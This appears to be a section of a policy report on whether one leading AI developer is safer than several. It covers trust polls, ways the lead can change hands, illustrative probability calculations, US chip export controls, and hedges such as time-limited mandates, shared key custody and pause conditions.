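Experts' doubts deserve more weight on technical questions than on political ones. Researchers who have trained large models are well placed to judge whether a company's precautions would work or whether officials understand what they are regulating, but they have no special insight into whether a president would leave office or a party leadership would keep a promise. Many experts also work for one of the organizations that might lead AI development. Neither survey included a question about who should run a project far ahead of all the others.

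### Trust and trustworthiness

Polls measure how much people trust a leader, but the safety of a single leader depends on whether it is trustworthy. A trustworthy leader is competent and honest, and would keep its promises even if it could get away with breaking them.

Trust still has practical value. Sargent and colleagues cite earlier research linking trust in institutions to acceptance of new technologies and compliance with the rules for them. A trusted leader would probably face fewer strikes, leaks and attempts to undo its work after an election. It would also have a better claim to legitimacy, although popularity does not legitimize power that a leader took unlawfully or will not give back.

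Polls provide much less evidence about competence. Most of the public either believes China is ahead or doesn't know who is, so it can hardly judge which laboratory has the best safety methods. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, also warns that AI is a varied and shifting concept, so when two people give the same answer, one may be thinking of a chatbot and the other of a superintelligence.

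Trust surveys are least informative about how a leader would behave once nobody could stop it. Suppose there were 100 possible leaders, half of whom would restrain themselves after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the public trusted 30 of those 50 and 25 of the others, a trusted leader would have about a 55 percent chance of showing restraint, only slightly better than the 50 percent for a leader picked at random. The public might do worse than that, since voters have never seen any of the candidates with such power. The 24-country survey on strong leaders and military rule also found that some voters like leaders who face few checks.

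Trust in a regulator is also a poor guide to trust in an operator. Most people accept that an aviation authority decides which aircraft may fly, but would not conclude that it should own every airline. If a regulator fails, others can notice, whereas a leader far ahead in AI would hold the power itself. The RAND survey question was about managing and operating AI, but Sargent and colleagues present the answers as views on who should oversee it.

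Public distrust can make a leader more trustworthy if it leads to outside checks. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. A company that people already trusted would face less pressure to accept such standards or to host outside evaluators like those now at Anthropic and OpenAI.

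## What happens to a plan for a single leader if the wrong one leads?

Supporters of a single leader usually have a particular one in mind, but their efforts may help a different one. An actor without the competence, values or accountability that the plan assumed could win the race, or take over a project that began under a suitable leader. Everything the plan did to create a large lead would then benefit that actor.

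### How the leader can change

A rival can overtake the leader. Google DeepMind was ahead when OpenAI's founders set out to beat it, OpenAI had the best models in 2023, and Anthropic has the strongest released model now. A law written in 2015 to protect the leader would have protected Google.

Theft could give another group the lead without a race. In early 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. LLaMA was not the most capable model of its day, and there is no well-documented theft of a leading company's best weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a slower kind of copying, called distillation. The three US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of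 collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024 to train their own. Distillation only works on models that the leader lets people use, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best model internal, but the weights could still be stolen.

A government can take over a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure, and he gave the mills back. The courts might protect an AI company in the same way, but two months could be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

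Elections can change a government's policy without changing who owns anything. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and that it lasted until Donald Trump took office in January 2025. A leader's death can have the same effect. Bostrom points out that Vice President Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project until Franklin Roosevelt died. Less than four months later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

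Coups are rarer, but in April 1961 French generals in Algeria rebelled while France had a nuclear device at a test site in the Sahara. France exploded the device as the revolt was collapsing, and some historians think it did so to keep the device from the rebels. A government could delete a model's weights for the same reason, but this would work only if it still controlled every copy.

Finally, an insider can capture a project without changing its name or rules. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, when the job was largely administrative, and used his control over appointments to defeat better-known rivals. No AI company has had a comparable case. The nearest is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, days after its board dismissed him.

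A single project could face several of these changes. If overtaking, theft, a takeover, a change of government and insider capture each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the intended leader would avoid all five only 59 percent of the time. The chance of ending up with a worse leader would be lower than the remaining 41 percent, because some replacements would be no worse than the original. Even so, planners probably should not assume that their preferred project will lead.

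### Averaging over the possible leaders

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 if either a careful company or a democracy leads, 0.2 if an autocracy leads, and 0.45 with several developers. A supporter of the company and a supporter of the democracy would each compare 0.5 with 0.45 and conclude that a single leader is safer.

Now suppose that if there is a single leader, it is the company with probability 0.3, the democracy with 0.5 and the autocracy with 0.2. The average chance of a good outcome is

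0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

which is worse than 0.45. Both supporters are right about their own favourite, but if they work together to bring about a single leader of some kind, they make a good outcome slightly less likely.

The result is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Change | One leader | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.45 |
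| The autocracy's chance of leading falls to 0.15 and the democracy's rises to 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| A good outcome under the autocracy has a chance of 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| A good outcome with several developers has a chance of 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| One democratic leader in ten turns autocratic | 0.425 | 0.45 |

Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so the example can't settle whether a single leader is a good idea. It is more useful for comparing policies. If a policy moves one percentage point of probability from an autocratic leader to a democratic one, the chance of a good outcome rises by 0.3 points. If it moves one point from a single leader of unknown identity to several developers, the chance rises by only 0.01 points. On these numbers, changing who leads has 30 times the effect of changing whether there is a single leader. The ratio would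 be smaller if the example didn't make a single leader of unknown identity and several developers almost equally good, but a policy can clearly improve one of these probabilities while worsening the other.

### Which policies still help under the wrong leader?

Forethought recommends work that would be useful whether the West has one AGI project or several. The same test can be applied to the leader's identity:

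| Policy | If the intended actor leads | If the wrong actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing alignment research | Loss of control is less likely | Loss of control is still less likely |
| Developing tests for hidden loyalties | The leader can check its own models | Outsiders can check them too, if they have access and good enough AI |
| Developing ways to verify agreements | The leader can reassure its rivals | Rivals can hold the leader to a deal, if they still have bargaining power |
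| Protecting model weights | The lead lasts longer | The wrong actor's lead lasts longer |
| Pooling computing power | The leader has more time for safety | The wrong actor gets all of it |
| Nationalisation | Officials can impose one safety standard | A single election or appointment can hand over the whole project |
| Removing domestic competitors | No domestic rival cuts corners | No domestic rival can expose or match the leader |

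Even the first three policies have exceptions. Alignment research that makes an AI obey its operator would also make a dictator's police drones more reliable. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship worse than losing control of AI could therefore have a reason to keep the research secret. A compromise is to favour research on AI that refuses illegal orders.

The last three policies are hard to undo. If Congress regretted a merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it could order a breakup, but one organization would control the staff, chips and best models, and its leaders would have little reason to cooperate. Merging them therefore means trusting every later leader of the project as well as the first.

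### Chip export controls

Export controls are the most important policy the United States already uses to preserve its lead. Since October 2022, it has restricted China's access to the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. If an autocracy would be the wrong leader, the controls clearly help, but they do not favour a careful American developer over a careless one.

They also concentrate computing power in American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced AI chips, because the US government thinks chips sold there are more likely to end up in China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt even when they operate in those countries, if the seller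 reports the sale.

The main part of the rule concerns remote access. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in other countries' data centres. The US government now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides certain foreign companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. These are companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already above that limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

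Third, the controls concentrate discretion. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. The November rule took effect without the usual period for public comment beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the work, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A small group of officials can therefore change which companies and countries may build large AI systems, and the next president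 will inherit that power.

The H200 licences show how generously the government can use this discretion. By May 11, 2026, it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

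Congress may soon take some decisions about chip exports away from the president. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track them. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would also bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach both measures to the annual defence bill, which is not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, endorsed the plan on December 3. Moving power from the president to Congress is probably the most valuable part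 of the plan as a safeguard against the wrong leader.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the controls. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Smuggling doesn't explain all of that gap, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it was sent, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Smuggling reduces the benefit of the controls without reducing the concentration, since the smuggled chips go to China and not to, say, a Brazilian cloud company.

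A different criticism is that the controls help China's own chipmakers. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, an investment commentary, argues that China's loss of access to Nvidia gives Huawei and Cambricon customers that subsidies could not provide. China's shortage of computing power suggests that this help has not yet offset the controls' effect. Over time, though, that help could leave the United States worse off if China took the lead with its own chips, because Washington could no longer restrain China by withholding American ones.

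In the illustrative example, shifting 5 percentage points of the probability of leading from the autocracy to the democracy was enough to make a single leader better than several developers. The export controls might do that, but the gain would disappear if they also made the democratic leader about 9 percentage points more likely to turn autocratic. That seems a large effect for export controls alone, so they probably pass this test, though they might not if combined with nationalisation and a merger of the leading companies. Export controls are also easier to reverse than nationalisation or a merger, as the H20 episode showed.

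### Hedges and their costs

A government could give a project a time-limited mandate, which would expire unless the legislature renewed it. The United States did something similar when it took over its railways in December 1917. Congress promised to return them within 21 months of a peace treaty, and the owners had them back in March 1920. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and for centuries they stepped down. But Sulla and later Caesar had armies that nobody else could defeat, and Sulla took the office without a time limit and Caesar took it for life.

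A deadline on the mandate works best on a leader who still needs other people, so it should fall before the lead becomes decisive. But an approaching deadline also gives the project a reason to hurry. A director with four months left might skip a safety test that takes six, and a hostile rival might stall negotiations until the mandate expired.

Shared custody means that no one person can use or change the model's weights alone. Suppose five people each hold a key. Each has a 20 percent chance of helping a usurper, and a separate 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request:

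| Keys needed | Chance that a usurper gets enough | Chance that refusals block legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring three keys out of five improves on a single holder in both respects, as long as the holders decide independently. Requiring all five would almost rule out a usurper but make the project nearly unusable. The arrangement also has to cover the data centres, because otherwise a leader could bypass the other key holders by training a new model.

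Conditions for pausing usually concern what an AI can do, but they could also cover who is in charge. The project might halt automatically when someone steals its weights, a new president takes office or the board dismisses the director, and restart only after an outside body approves the new arrangements. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to keep the option of giving up on AGI, and to plan from the start for what it would do with a decisive advantage. If officials decide such things before they know who will hold the power, they are more likely to write rules they could accept under an opponent.

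A halt would lose time when the project most needed it. A thief who had just copied the weights would not pause, so the project would give up more of its lead just after the theft had shrunk it. Rivals could also deliberately trigger a halt, for instance by faking evidence of a theft. A shorter pause, during which safety research and defensive work continued, would set the project back less but give the outside body less time to investigate.

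The most robust hedge is probably a second capable developer under separate control, a few months behind the leader. It could check the leader's models and take over if the leader failed, but it would also make the race closer and give spies another target. In the example, if the second developer raised the chance of a good outcome under an autocratic leader from 0.2 to 0.3, it would be worth keeping as long as it lowered the chance under the other leaders by less than 0.025. But a second American developer might do little against a Chinese leader, so most of its value lies in restraining an American leader that goes wrong.

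### Does backing nobody avoid the problem?

Someone who distrusts every candidate might prefer not to help any of them get ahead. Supporters of a single leader can reply, much as Anthropic does about pausing alone, that refusing to help also helps somebody to lead. Bostrom answers complaints that his shareholding model is unfair by asking "compared to what?", and the same question applies here.

The reply has some force. The figure of 0.45 for several developers assumes that there will go on being several. Suppose instead that competition lasts only 60 percent of the time, and otherwise one actor pulls ahead anyway, with a 30 percent chance of being the autocracy because nobody tried to prevent it. The chance of a good outcome without a plan is then

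0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.434

which is slightly worse than the plan's 0.44.

But people who decline to back a leader can still try to keep the worst candidates from winning. They could help every democratic developer protect its weights, or support export controls while opposing a merger of the American companies. If this cut the autocracy's share of single-leader cases back to 20 percent, the chance of a good outcome would rise to 0.446, and backing nobody would again be slightly better than the plan.
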